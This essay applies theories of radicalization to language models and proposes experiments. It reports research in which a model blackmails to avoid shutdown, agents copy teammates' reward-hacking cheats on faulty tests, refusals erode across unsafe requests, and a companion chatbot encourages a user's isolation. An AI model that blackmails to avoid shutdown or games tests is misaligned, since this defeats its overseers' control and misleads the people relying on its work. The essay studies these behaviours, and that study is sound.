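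Other explanations are possible. The programme also separated leaders from followers, so it changed detainees' social networks as well as their need for significance. Detainees also had an obvious reason to tell their captors' researchers that they had become moderate. Ilankai Tamil Sangam's *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program* disputes the use of these surveys to present the government's programme as a success.

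### A motive that may explain too much

McCauley and Moskalenko object that the quest for significance is so general that they can't tell how it differs from the relative deprivation on the staircase model's ground floor. Theories of relative deprivation already predict that people who think their status is too low will become angry and aggressive. They add that security officials may find a quest for significance harder to spot than a specific grievance or a friendship with a known militant.

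Kruglanski and colleagues apply the idea very widely. They count revenge, loyalty to a leader and feminism as special cases of the quest for significance, and in one experiment they used sexual guilt as a stand-in for lost significance. If every strong motive is a quest for significance, no terrorist's motive could count against the theory.

One defence of the theory is that it also covers people who have lost nothing but see a chance of glory, which relative deprivation doesn't easily explain. The theory also predicts that if a man turns to violence because he feels worthless, success in an unrelated career should make violence less attractive to him, even if nobody has dealt with his original grievance. If the grievance itself drives him, the career should help much less. We can use the same prediction to distinguish a need from a grievance in a language model.

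### What a need would look like in a model

Under the theory, a state in a model would have to meet three conditions to count as a counterpart of the need for significance. Humiliation would have to raise it, and it would have to stay raised after the conversation moved on. While raised, it would have to override other priorities that normally guide the model's behavior, such as honesty or a user's safety. Recognition would have to lower it.

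A model can write about humiliation without having any such state, so evidence about its activations matters more here than what it writes about itself.

Some of the best evidence about such states comes from Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over those stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which gave a direction for each one. They then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

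The directions respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol for pain and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, activity along the "terrified" direction rose, although the rest of the cheerful message stayed the same.

To test whether the directions affect choices, the researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen over another half the time would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful"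 and 15% with "hostile". These effects are large, but they may not show that a mood governs the model's choices. The researchers added the direction only at the words describing the activity, so they may have changed how attractive the activity seemed.

The results on misbehaviour are more relevant, because in these tests an internal state helped to cause a harmful act. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion representations also affect how often the model cheats on tasks, flatters users and resorts to blackmail. A forum summary with the same title, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, adds that strengthening the "desperate" direction made the model more likely to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, and to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly.

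Desperation isn't a need for significance, though. In Kruglanski's theory, the quest for significance overrides other concerns, including survival, which is how the theory explains suicide bombers. A model that blackmails someone to avoid a shutdown is behaving more like a person who will do anything to survive.

The emotion directions also don't seem to last as a need would. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the current or next phrase, whether it belongs to the user, the Assistant or a character in a story. They found no evidence that the Assistant has an emotional state held in persistent neural activity. Some emotional context carries forward, however. When a user described plans for an anniversary party, the later layers represented the party as less happy if the user had first said the marriage was going badly than if they had said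 it was going well. The model can also look back at its earlier representations, so it could keep track of a character's emotions without holding them in one continuous state. It could therefore behave as if it held a grudge by looking back at an earlier insult each time it replied.

As for humiliation, one test message told the model that its last response was completely unhelpful and a waste of the user's time. The model seemed to prepare a calm reply, and activation along the "loving" direction rose just before it answered, as it did for all the messages in that test. This reaction gives no sign of a frustrated need for respect, though a single complaint is a weak provocation.

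### Tedious work and rejected work

Repeated rejection might have more effect. Imas, Nguyen and Hall (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, gave agents (models that carry out a task over several steps) the part of "Worker C" in a team of four. The agent had to summarize a technical document for a manager. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four conditions independently:

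- The manager either accepted the work quickly with clear feedback or rejected adequate work for five or six rounds, saying only that it still didn't meet the requirements.
- Pay was equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip or a preference for a system with a human operator.
- The manager was either respectful or curt.
- Some agents learned that the company might shut down and replace poor performers.

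Afterwards, each agent filled in a survey of political attitudes. Agents whose work the manager had kept rejecting expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, and the largest change was in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. The shift was small, about 2–5% of the seven-point scale, but the agents' answers varied so little that for Claude it came to 0.6 standard deviations, conventionally a medium to large effect. Of the three models, only Claude also became more supportive of unions and redistribution.

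Neither the manager's manner nor the pay made much difference. This is hard to explain in terms of significance, since a curt manager and a coin flip that gives a colleague more money are both fairly direct signs of disrespect. A defender of the theory could reply that repeated failure is also a loss of significance, and was the strongest one in the experiment. But the rejections also filled the context with several more rounds of pointless work, which gave the model far more text to continue than a sentence about pay did.

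Imas and colleagues suggest that the agents took on the personas of people who do that kind of work. Human writing includes many workers who complain about arbitrary bosses, and the experiment supplied a worker, a boss and an arbitrary rule. Researchers could test this explanation by having a faulty program reject the summaries the same number of times, with no manager or team. If the agents' political attitudes didn't change, the story of worker and boss would probably explain the original shift.

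The attitudes could also pass to a new session. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers asked agents to write a note for a future instance of themselves. The notes rarely mentioned politics but usually described the working conditions. New agents that read notes from the tedious sessions had less faith in the system on average, even when their own work was easy. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro advised its reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice". A grievance can therefore outlast a conversation if someone saves it as text, but this is more limited than the lasting need the theory describes.

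The experiment measured what agents wrote in surveys, tweets and opinion pieces, not whether they worked less carefully or sabotaged anything. Some of their writing showed that they suspected they were being tested. The results fit learned imitation well, and they don't show that any state like resentment caused the answers.

Researchers could look for such a state with the test proposed for the insulted chatbot, replacing the insults with the rejections. They could give the model a neutral task before the survey and check whether activation along a direction such as "angry" or "ashamed" stays raised.

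Researchers could test whether the state is specifically a need for significance by offering agents substitutes before the survey. One group would hear that experts had praised their earlier work on an unrelated problem, a second would get equally pleasant news that had nothing to do with them, and a third would get an explanation and an apology for the rejections. If a need for significance drives the change, the praise should reduce it more than the pleasant news does. If the agents are reacting to an unfair rule, the explanation should reduce it most. To test for crowding out, researchers could let agents gain recognition by revealing a user's private details and see whether rejected agents do so more often than the others.

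### Narratives without a need

The narrative is the easiest of the three Ns to find in a model, because training text is full of grievances, culprits and justifications for violence. Narratives also change how models act. In pretraining experiments by Tice and colleagues, stories about well-behaved AIs made a model much less likely to choose harmful actions. The experiments didn't first use humiliation to arouse a need for significance, so the effect didn't depend on such a need.

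The 3N model claims more specifically that a need and a narrative together have an effect that neither has alone. Researchers could test this by either rejecting or accepting agents' work, then giving them a text that recommends either sabotage or generosity as the way to earn respect. If the claim holds for agents, the text should influence rejected agents more than accepted ones, making them more destructive if it recommends sabotage and more generous if it recommends generosity. If the text has the same effect on both groups, the rejection adds nothing and a need for significance isn't part of the explanation.

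### When a teammate's cheat is accepted

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a large set of experiments relevant to the network part of the theory. Agents were given programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, so agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code and fail.

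When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could read a shared record in which a teammate's cheat was marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. One accepted cheat was often enough to cause a large increase. In GPT-4.1, for example, it raised cheating from 9% to 86%.

The experiments include several comparisons that separate social approval from simpler influences, and most of the results fit the simpler influences better. The pattern still looks a lot like a radical network, where members see one of their own break a rule, see the group approve, and do the same.

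Agents can cheat without a teammate. Vaid gave single agents an empty record and one extra sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. In another experiment, a cheating teammate endorsed the cheat in the team chat. The endorsement didn't increase cheating, as it should have if agents wanted a peer's approval; 53 of 84 cheated with it and 54 of 84 without it. Seeing honest teammates fail also made some agents cheat. After six failures, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

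One of Vaid's two explanations is that the word "accepted" works as permission. When the record also included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid also trained a classifier to detect from Llama 3.1 8B's activations whether the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), reading a cheat labeled "accepted" scored 0.49, and reading the same cheat without the label scored 0.35. This difference fits the explanation, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

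The other explanation is that the record shows agents a method that works. This would explain why agents kept cheating without approval. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Neither explanation involves a wish to matter. Vaid compares the results to research on social norms, which finds that people break rules more readily after seeing others break them. One result suggests a small social influence. All 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, while 72 of 84 copied the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt. To argue that significance plays a part, someone would have to show that agents given the same record copy more after a humiliation than after praise.

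The tendency to cheat lasted within a conversation but mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the record, the cheating rate was 70% if their first record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% if it had been empty. For fresh agents, the figures were 39% and 32%. Notes passed on more of the change in Imas and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because those agents had been asked to record what they had noticed and learned about their situation.

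Networks can also restrain their members. In one experiment, a warning from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Warnings were much less effective when the record marked the cheat as officially accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated after one. Behavior also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

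## Identity fusion and the replacement of one persona by another

Identity fusion theory is about people so attached to their group that they treat a threat to it as a threat to themselves. An agent can copy a teammate's cheat without any such attachment. The psychologists William Swann and Ángel Gómez began working on the theory in 2005, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Madrid train bombings of 2004. They wanted to know what made the attackers willing to die, and the leading theory of group psychology explained prejudice better than self-sacrifice.

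### Two selves at once

Social psychologists distinguish the personal self, meaning the qualities that make someone an individual, from the social self, meaning the groups the person belongs to. In the classic theory of group identification, the more people think of themselves in terms of one, the less they do in terms of the other. When people act as Spaniards, for example, they think of themselves less as individuals and see one another as interchangeable examples of the group.

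Swann, Klein and Gómez (2024), in *Comprehensive Identity fusion theory (CIFT)*, argue that the personal self stays active in fusion, while the border between self and group becomes porous. Fused people draw strength from the group and look for ways to strengthen it. Swann and colleagues compare asking why fused people defend the group to asking why anyone would protect an arm or a leg.

The two theories predict opposite effects from drawing attention to the personal self. It should weaken commitment to the group if the personal and group selves compete, and strengthen it if they are fused. In one set of experiments, researchers challenged people's views of their own qualities by giving them unexpectedly positive feedback. Strongly fused participants then became more willing to endorse fighting and dying for their group, but weakly fused participants didn't. Strongly fused high-school students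 also gave more money to a group member in need after sprinting or playing dodgeball.

Fused people often think of other group members as family, and imprisoned gang members described fellow members this way in interviews. *When group membership gets personal* (2012), the original statement of the theory, uses this to explain why people make sacrifices for strangers. People form close ties in a small group such as a work team (local fusion) and can project similar ties onto a large group such as a nation (extended fusion).

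Whitehouse, Jong and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences*, doubt that a mistaken sense of kinship is the whole explanation. Humans have ways of recognizing their relatives, which should prevent the mistake. In a survey after Libya's 2011 uprising, frontline fighters were also more likely than non-fighters to feel more fused with their battalion than with their family.

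Researchers measure fusion mainly with a pictorial measure and a verbal scale. The pictorial measure shows five pairs of increasingly overlapping circles, with one circle in each pair representing the self and the other the group, and people choose the pair that fits them. The verbal scale has seven statements, including "I am one with my group" and "I make my group strong". Only the verbal scale measures whether people feel that they and the group strengthen each other.

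### Shared suffering and shared essence

Shared suffering is one route to fusion. Whitehouse and colleagues built an evolutionary model in which groups that have suffered a loss must cooperate more to survive, so natural selection favours people who do more for those they have suffered with. They tested its predictions in eight studies with 2,836 people. Among 725 fans of English football clubs, those of losing clubs were more willing than those of winning clubs to sacrifice themselves for a fellow fan in an imagined emergency. Fusion statistically accounted for part of the link, but the correlation was only 0.12, or about 1.4% of the variation.

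Reflection may turn suffering into identity fusion. *Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection* (Jong, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 194 Republicans and Unionists in Northern Ireland. People who had suffered more for their side had reflected on it more, and those who had reflected more were more fused. The data fitted the reverse order about as well, in which fused people suffer more, perhaps because they take more risks. The Boston Marathon bombing allowed a better test because people could hardly have sought it out. Reminding people of the bombing increased their fusion if they had experienced it negatively.

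The other route to fusion is a sense of shared essence, such as common genes or core values. Identical twins report more fusion with each other than non-identical twins do, and more willingness to make sacrifices. Swann and colleagues add that people fuse more with groups that see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unflattering.

Fusion that comes from shared suffering can fade. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 22,826 people in Spain between 2017 and 2022. On a scale from 0 to 6, average fusion with the country was 2.31 in 2019, rose to 2.72 in the first year of the pandemic, and fell to 2.43 in 2021 and 2.21 in 2022. Each survey had different participants, so the results can't show whether any individual became fused and then stopped being fused. Smaller surveys in Ukraine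 found that fusion with the country and with democracy had risen one month into the war and fallen eight months later.

### Leaders, causes and values

The theory at first dealt mainly with groups. In the 2024 revision, Swann and colleagues extend it to leaders, causes, values and brands. Most of Donald Trump's supporters were more loyal to him than to the Republican party, while Hillary Clinton's reported more fusion with the Democratic party than with her. Imprisoned jihadists were more fused with their religion than with Muslims as a group. Because people can't have family ties to a value, Swann and colleagues treat family-like ties as helping fusion but not as necessary for it.

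It also drops the claim that fusion is irrevocable. People who are more fused than others tend to remain so for months, but the average level of fusion can change, and experiences such as betrayal by the group's leaders can make members leave.

Fusion theory claims that the personal and social selves both stay active, and it makes predictions such as the one about challenges to the personal self. Without these, fusion has so many possible targets that it could become another name for caring a great deal.

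Swann and colleagues find that fusion predicts support for violence mainly when people believe their group is under threat. Among pacifists, they expect fusion to have little effect on support for violence, or even to reduce it. Strongly fused people can be friendlier than others towards outsiders who pose no threat.

### How well fusion predicts extremism

In *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021) compared fusion with two rival explanations for self-sacrifice. One is sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other benefits, and the other is moral convictions, which people hold as matters of right and wrong whatever the authorities think. In six studies, participants gave their views on gun rights or abortion and rated how willing they were to fight and die for those views.

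Fusion, sacred values and moral convictions each predicted willingness when considered alone, but fusion was consistently the strongest predictor when all three were considered together. In the first study, with 291 Americans, one extra point on the seven-point fusion scale went with 0.18 extra points of willingness, compared with 0.08 for sacred values. Moral convictions added nothing significant. The difference between fusion and sacred values fell just short of statistical significance, and the three measures together explained only 19% of the variation in willingness.

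The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 90 studies with 36,880 participants, *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023). It found an average correlation of 0.50 between fusion and extreme attitudes or intentions, compared with 0.37 for ordinary identification. Fusion therefore accounts for about 25% of the variation in those attitudes or intentions, and identification for about 14%.

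Fusion did better than identification in published studies but not in unpublished ones, which may mean that journals favoured results supporting the theory. In the 30 studies that measured both, however, fusion did better whether or not the study was published. The verbal fusion scale did not do significantly better than the most common identification scale, which includes the item "When someone criticises [group], it feels like a personal insult". Varmann and colleagues, who include Gómez, leave open whether that scale measures something close to fusion or whether fusion and identification are less distinct than the theory requires.

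Nearly all of this research measures stated willingness, because researchers can't ethically test whether people would die for a group. Most of the answers come from people in Spain and the United States who face no such choice. Most studies also measured fusion and willingness at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Varmann and colleagues think the average correlation is probably inflated. Some evidence comes from people who have acted. Imprisoned jihadists are more fused with their religion than Muslims imprisoned for other crimes, but researchers measured this after the acts.

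A language model's stated willingness to die for a cause would be even weaker evidence than a person's. The person at least has a life to lose, while a model can produce the same sentence for any cause on request.

### What could be fused in a model

Identity fusion joins a self to something else, so a model would need a self that could fuse. The weights are a poor candidate for that self because they can produce a zealot as well as a consultant, so they don't belong to any one character. A single conversation is too short-lived, although its text can record an ordeal the model and a user went through together.

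In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) define an agent's identity as the set of attributes that stay nearly the same over a chosen period, so what counts as identity depends heavily on the period. A model's identity over one afternoon might include a nickname from the user and the project they are working on, but over a thousand separate conversations it would include only what the weights produce every time, such as the Assistant's helpful manner.

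The Assistant persona comes closest to a personal self. Its traits exist before any bond forms, and researchers can measure them in each new conversation. The bond could be with a user, a team of agents, a developer or a cause.

An adopted role is easy to mistake for identity fusion in the Assistant itself. If someone tells a model to play a soldier who would die for his regiment, the soldier is fused with the regiment, but the Assistant is no more fused with it than an actor playing the soldier would be.

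### Full and partial roles

A strongly fused soldier still has his own name, habits and opinions. The way Lu and colleagues sorted the answers behind their role vectors helps show whether a model keeps anything comparable when it takes on a role. Their judge model labelled an answer "fully role-playing" if the model took on the role and never mentioned being an AI, and "somewhat role-playing" if the model still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's attributes.

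They then tested whether steering could push models from partial to full role-playing, using 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually play these roles while still calling themselves AIs. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen identified itself as Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to be "Alex Carter", a software developer with over a decade of experience. All three models adopted new identities more often when steered this way, although Gemma rarely claimed to be human.

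In these tests, the new identity grows stronger as the Assistant persona weakens. The same is true of the mixture of characters described earlier, where a radical character gains weight only if others lose it. Classic identification theory describes this kind of competition between selves, and fusion theory rejects it. Strong drift is therefore more like the older picture of people losing themselves in a group than like fusion. The likeness is limited, though, because a strongly drifted model can take on a new name and career, which people who act as Spaniards don't usually do.

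The zealot role, which portrays total devotion to a cause, also suggests replacement. In Gemma and Llama, it is among the five roles whose activations are least similar to the default Assistant's. But fool and hoarder are on both lists too, so the distance may have more to do with lacking the Assistant's calm and orderly manner than with devotion. In Qwen, the least similar roles include poet, leviathan and pirate instead. The models were also instructed to play a zealot, so the result doesn't show where an Assistant that gradually became devoted to something would end up.

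Partial role-playing looks more like fusion because two identities appear in the same answer. But the label depends only on whether the model calls itself an AI. A model that calls itself an AI could still help plan an attack, and one that claims to be Alex Carter could refuse.

Lu and colleagues also found a direction in Qwen and Llama that runs, loosely speaking, from collective characters such as a hive or a swarm to individual ones such as a teenager. A hive mind has no personal self, so a model that moved towards the collective end would be losing its individuality. This would differ from fusion, in which people keep their personal selves.

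### Signs of loyalty

In-group bias is the weakest candidate for a counterpart to fusion. People often complete sentences that begin "We are" with kinder words than sentences that begin "They are", so a model that predicts their text would do the same. The bias also requires no sacrifice from the model. Varmann and colleagues note that ordinary identification often accounts for mild favouritism of this kind, whereas fusion theory tries to explain extreme acts.

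It would be more telling if a model gave something up to protect another model. Suppose an agent has to grade a second agent's work and has read that the developer will delete any agent that fails. If the grader passes bad work, it fails at its own task but saves the other agent. (In Vaid's experiments, copying a teammate helped an agent to pass its task, so they didn't test for sacrifice.)

The grader might do this without any bond, either because its training discourages it from causing harm or because it is imitating stories in which machines take each other's side. The research on twins suggests a way to distinguish these explanations from fusion. Researchers could show the grader the same bad work each time but describe its author as a copy of the grader, another company's model or a human employee about to lose a job. If the grader is generally reluctant to cause harm, it should protect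 all three. If it is fused with the copy through shared essence, it should protect the copy most, although a grader imitating stories about loyal machines might also favour the two AIs over the human.

Long companion chats contain the most explicit language of devotion. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and later said they would never talk to anyone else. Qwen replied, "I will be with you forever". In another, Llama first described its goal as providing assistance but eventually wrote to the user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before", although it had no record of other users to compare.

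The behaviour mostly doesn't match fusion, although the language resembles it. Fused people defend the target of their fusion, whereas Qwen encouraged the user's isolation and missed a possible reference to suicide. Its promise also required no sacrifice. In both conversations, the model moved away from the Assistant as its claims of a bond grew stronger. When the researchers replayed Qwen's conversation with activation capping, it still offered emotional support but encouraged the user to connect with other people. Qwen's claim to be the user's only companion therefore seems to have depended on moving away from the Assistant, as replacement predicts. However, the evidence comes from only a few conversations designed to go wrong.

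The finding about being known suggests another way to test whether the Assistant can fuse. If it can, it should form a stronger bond with a user who accurately describes it as a language model than with an equally warm user who insists it is secretly human. A model that just agrees with its user should express equal devotion to both.

### Scoring a transcript for fusion

Researchers can also estimate fusion from what people write. Wright, An and Ahn (2025), in *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)*, start from the idea that fused people use words for themselves and words for their group almost interchangeably. Their program hides the group words in a text and has a small language model estimate how well words such as "I" and "me" would fit the gaps. This gives a score $S_{I\to T}$, where $I$ stands for identity and $T$ for the target of fusion. It then hides the words for the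 self and tests the group words, which gives $S_{T\to I}$. The combined score $f$ is given by

$$\frac{1}{f}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{S_{I\to T}}+\frac{1}{S_{T\to I}}\right)$$

This kind of average stays low unless both scores are high, which fits the idea that fusion runs in both directions. For example, with scores of 0.4 and 0.1, $f$ is 0.16, while the ordinary average is 0.25. A separate score measures how well family words fit in place of group words. CLIFS combines these scores with word counts and other features of the text.

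Wright and colleagues trained their model mainly on essays by 871 people who had written for six to eight minutes about their country, religion or university and had also filled in the verbal scale. On essays it hadn't seen, the model's estimates correlated at 0.63 with the writers' scores on that scale and were off by about one point out of seven on average. In a separate comparison, it sorted essays into low, medium and high fusion better than a human rater did, but there was only one rater.

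To apply CLIFS to a model, researchers could copy a conversation at several points and ask the model in each copy to write about its relationship with the user or team. The request should resemble the one in the original study, because CLIFS was trained on essays and may score ordinary chat inaccurately. Scores from fresh conversations would provide a baseline.

A rising score would show that the model had begun to write more like a fused person, but this is weak evidence of fusion because a model can write that way on request. To enlarge CLIFS's training data, Wright and colleagues had GPT-4o write texts at each level of fusion, and it produced 82 of the 328 high-fusion texts in the enlarged set. A high score also can't distinguish an Assistant that has become devoted to a team from a zealot persona that has replaced the Assistant, since both might write "we" where others would write "I".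 The score measures wording, so it doesn't show whether the model would sacrifice anything.

### A test for two selves

A better test would measure whether the bond makes a model accept losses for the bond's target while the Assistant's own traits remain measurable. "Loss" needs a definition because a model has no life or savings to risk. It could mean a worse result by the standard in the model's instructions, such as a lower score on its task.

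Suppose a faulty server keeps destroying the work of an agent and its teammate during a long project. In a control version, the agent suffers the same losses alone and the teammate arrives afterwards. In both versions, the teammate then runs out of computing time, and the agent may donate some of its own, which will lower its score. In other copies of the conversation, an unfamiliar agent needs the time instead. The researchers also ask copies unrelated questions to check whether the agent is still honest, still refuses harmful requests and still describes itself as the Assistant. They compare the results after the shared ordeal with those from the control.

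| Donations to the teammate | Donations to a stranger | The Assistant's traits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | No change | Remain | Possible fusion |
| Rise | No change | Fade | A loyal character has replaced the Assistant |
| Rise | Rise | Remain | General generosity |
| No change | No change | Remain | No bond, whatever the agent writes about one |

Activation capping could then help distinguish fusion from replacement. Holding the model in the Assistant's range should stop the extra donations if a loyal character has replaced the Assistant, but not if the Assistant itself is fused. The donation has to be harmless because capping also makes models less likely to do harm. It might therefore stop a fused Assistant from committing a harmful act of loyalty, which would make fusion look like replacement.

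Recovery from drift offers a similar test without any access to the activations. Perrier and Bennett measure recovery as

$$R = 1-\frac{d_{\text{after}}}{d_{\text{drifted}}}$$

where $d_{\text{drifted}}$ is how far an agent's answers have moved from its original ones, and $d_{\text{after}}$ is how far away they still are after some corrective messages. If the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.1, $R$ is 0.8. Researchers could let a model drift in a companion chat, bring it back with ordinary questions until $R$ is close to 1, and then give it a chance to make a sacrifice for the user. If the loyalty belonged to a replacement character, it should have gone. If it remains, the Assistant may have acquired it, although the model could also be trying to stay consistent with promises still in its context.

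The most distinctive test would repeat the experiment on the personal self. After the shared ordeal, researchers would tell some agents that they are far more talented than they had claimed, then check whether those agents donate more to the teammate. The increase should appear only in agents that already have a bond. Imitation would be a less obvious explanation for this result than for a vow of loyalty, because soldiers in stories often swear loyalty to their comrades but rarely become readier to die for them after excessive praise. The model could still have learned the pattern from the psychologists' papers.

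## Small acts that lead to larger ones, in people and in models

Significance-quest theory and fusion theory explain what people do by what they feel, whereas the slippery-slope account starts with the acts. McCauley and Moskalenko define a slippery slope as taking part in progressively more radical acts that end in terrorism, and they count it among the mechanisms that can lead to radical action without radical ideas. They also summarize John Horgan's similar account of how people usually become terrorists. A person begins with legal activism, moves on to small jobs for a violent group, such as carrying messages or scouting, and only later shoots people or plants bombs.

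Small acts can explain larger ones only if each act makes the next one easier. The usual reason is that people adjust their beliefs to justify what they have done. A student who has carried a parcel for an armed group has a motive to decide that its cause is just. Once she believes that, hiding a gun for the group is a smaller step than it would have been before. Unlike the staircase model, this account doesn't need a fixed set of stages.

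### Discomfort or inference

Psychologists have two main explanations for why beliefs follow acts. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), people feel discomfort when their attitudes, beliefs and actions conflict, and they change something to relieve it. They can't undo a past act, so they often change the attitude. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory (1972), people infer their own attitudes partly from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it, much as they would infer a stranger's. This explanation doesn't require discomfort.

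In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do tedious tasks such as turning pegs, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. Dissonance theory explains this by saying that $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 was not, so the students who got $1 eased the conflict between what they had said and what they believed by changing their belief. Self-perception theory explains it equally well, since anyone who saw a man praise a task for $1 would assume that he liked it, and the man may reach the same conclusion about himself. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) note in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* that the rival theories often make indistinguishable predictions in the classic experiments.

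Researchers tested the theories against each other by manipulating the discomfort. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students a pill with no active ingredient before they wrote an essay against their own views. Students who expected the pill to make them tense changed their attitudes much less, apparently because they blamed the pill for their unease. Self-perception theory doesn't attribute attitude change to unease, so it can't easily explain this result.

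Three years later, Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper found that self-perception and dissonance theory apply to different cases. People who argued for a position they found unacceptable changed their attitudes only when they had nothing else to blame for their discomfort. If the position was more extreme than their own but still acceptable to them, they changed their attitudes whether or not they had something else to blame. Self-perception may therefore explain the early steps toward an extreme position, and dissonance the later ones.

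### How a model's replies affect later ones

A language model's earlier replies are part of its context, so they can shape later ones without any discomfort or self-image. (Users can also escalate their requests gradually, and models sometimes go along with a late request that they would have refused at the start.)

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested how a single reply affects the next one in 22 open models. He asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer. Then he asked a different question about chess and compared how likely the model was to say "yes" after each inserted answer. The two conversations differed only in the inserted word, so that word must have caused any difference. In 21 of the models, it changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points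 on average.

Armstrong also found that the effect depends mostly on one internal change, in which the first answer shifts the activations along a direction that is much the same for every topic. When he removed that direction, at most 17% of the effect remained, whereas removing a random direction from the post-trained models left at least 75%. Most claims about persona drift lack this kind of test, which intervenes on a step between the cause and the effect.

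But escalation requires each step to make another in the same direction more likely, and this doesn't happen reliably in language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a first "yes" made a second "yes" less likely for 81% of question pairs. Some of these reversals are reasonable, since an activity that counts as a sport is less likely to be mainly a hobby, but logic can't explain them all. On the same questions, a "yes" from one Qwen model made another "yes" more likely for 12% of pairs when the model was playing a survey respondent and for 81% when it was playing an assistant.

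Refusals look more like a slippery slope, where answering one unsafe request makes a model more likely to answer the next. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a series of unsafe requests. After refusing one request, the models refused the next about 90% of the time, but after answering one, they refused the next only about 33% of the time. Much of this gap may come from the requests themselves. The researchers had put similar requests next to each other, and a model that answers one mild request will probably answer another like it, whatever it has said before. The pattern weakened when they shuffled the topics, which could happen whether it came from the models' earlier responses or from the similarity of the requests.

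One common kind of human escalation is the sunk-cost effect, in which people keep putting money into a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for this effect and didn't find it.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* by Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), later published in *PNAS*, is the best-known test of dissonance in a language model. The researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay on a statistics topic. They then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin from its broad knowledge. Its ratings still shifted toward the essay's position. It rated his leadership 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale after a positive essay than after a negative one, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be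 as irrational as we are?* (2025). The team got the same result with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

A model that has just written 600 words of praise might continue praising even if it has no need to be consistent. Lehr and colleagues therefore added a condition from human research. When an employer orders someone to argue against their own views, the order explains the act, so both dissonance and self-perception theories predict little change in attitude. In a second study with 900 runs, they either ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay or told it that it could choose which kind to write, but that one would be more useful to them. The table gives GPT-4o's average rating of Putin in standard deviations from the overall mean.

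| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between positive and negative essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o had no choice and 2.32 when it did. Choice increased the effect by about a third, and differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, didn't explain the increase. But three quarters of the shift appeared without choice, which is unusual in people. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may come from the text in the model's context.

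In their reply, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025), Cummins, Elson and Hussey repeated the first study, but had the user supply the essay in some runs. The ratings shifted either way, so the model doesn't have to write the essay for the effect to occur. They didn't repeat the comparison between giving the model a choice and giving it orders, where a simple context effect doesn't predict a difference. They argue that small changes of wording often have odd effects on models, and that there is no evidence this one is different. In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data invalidate the critics' evidence, and that they only ever claimed that GPT-4o mimics dissonance.

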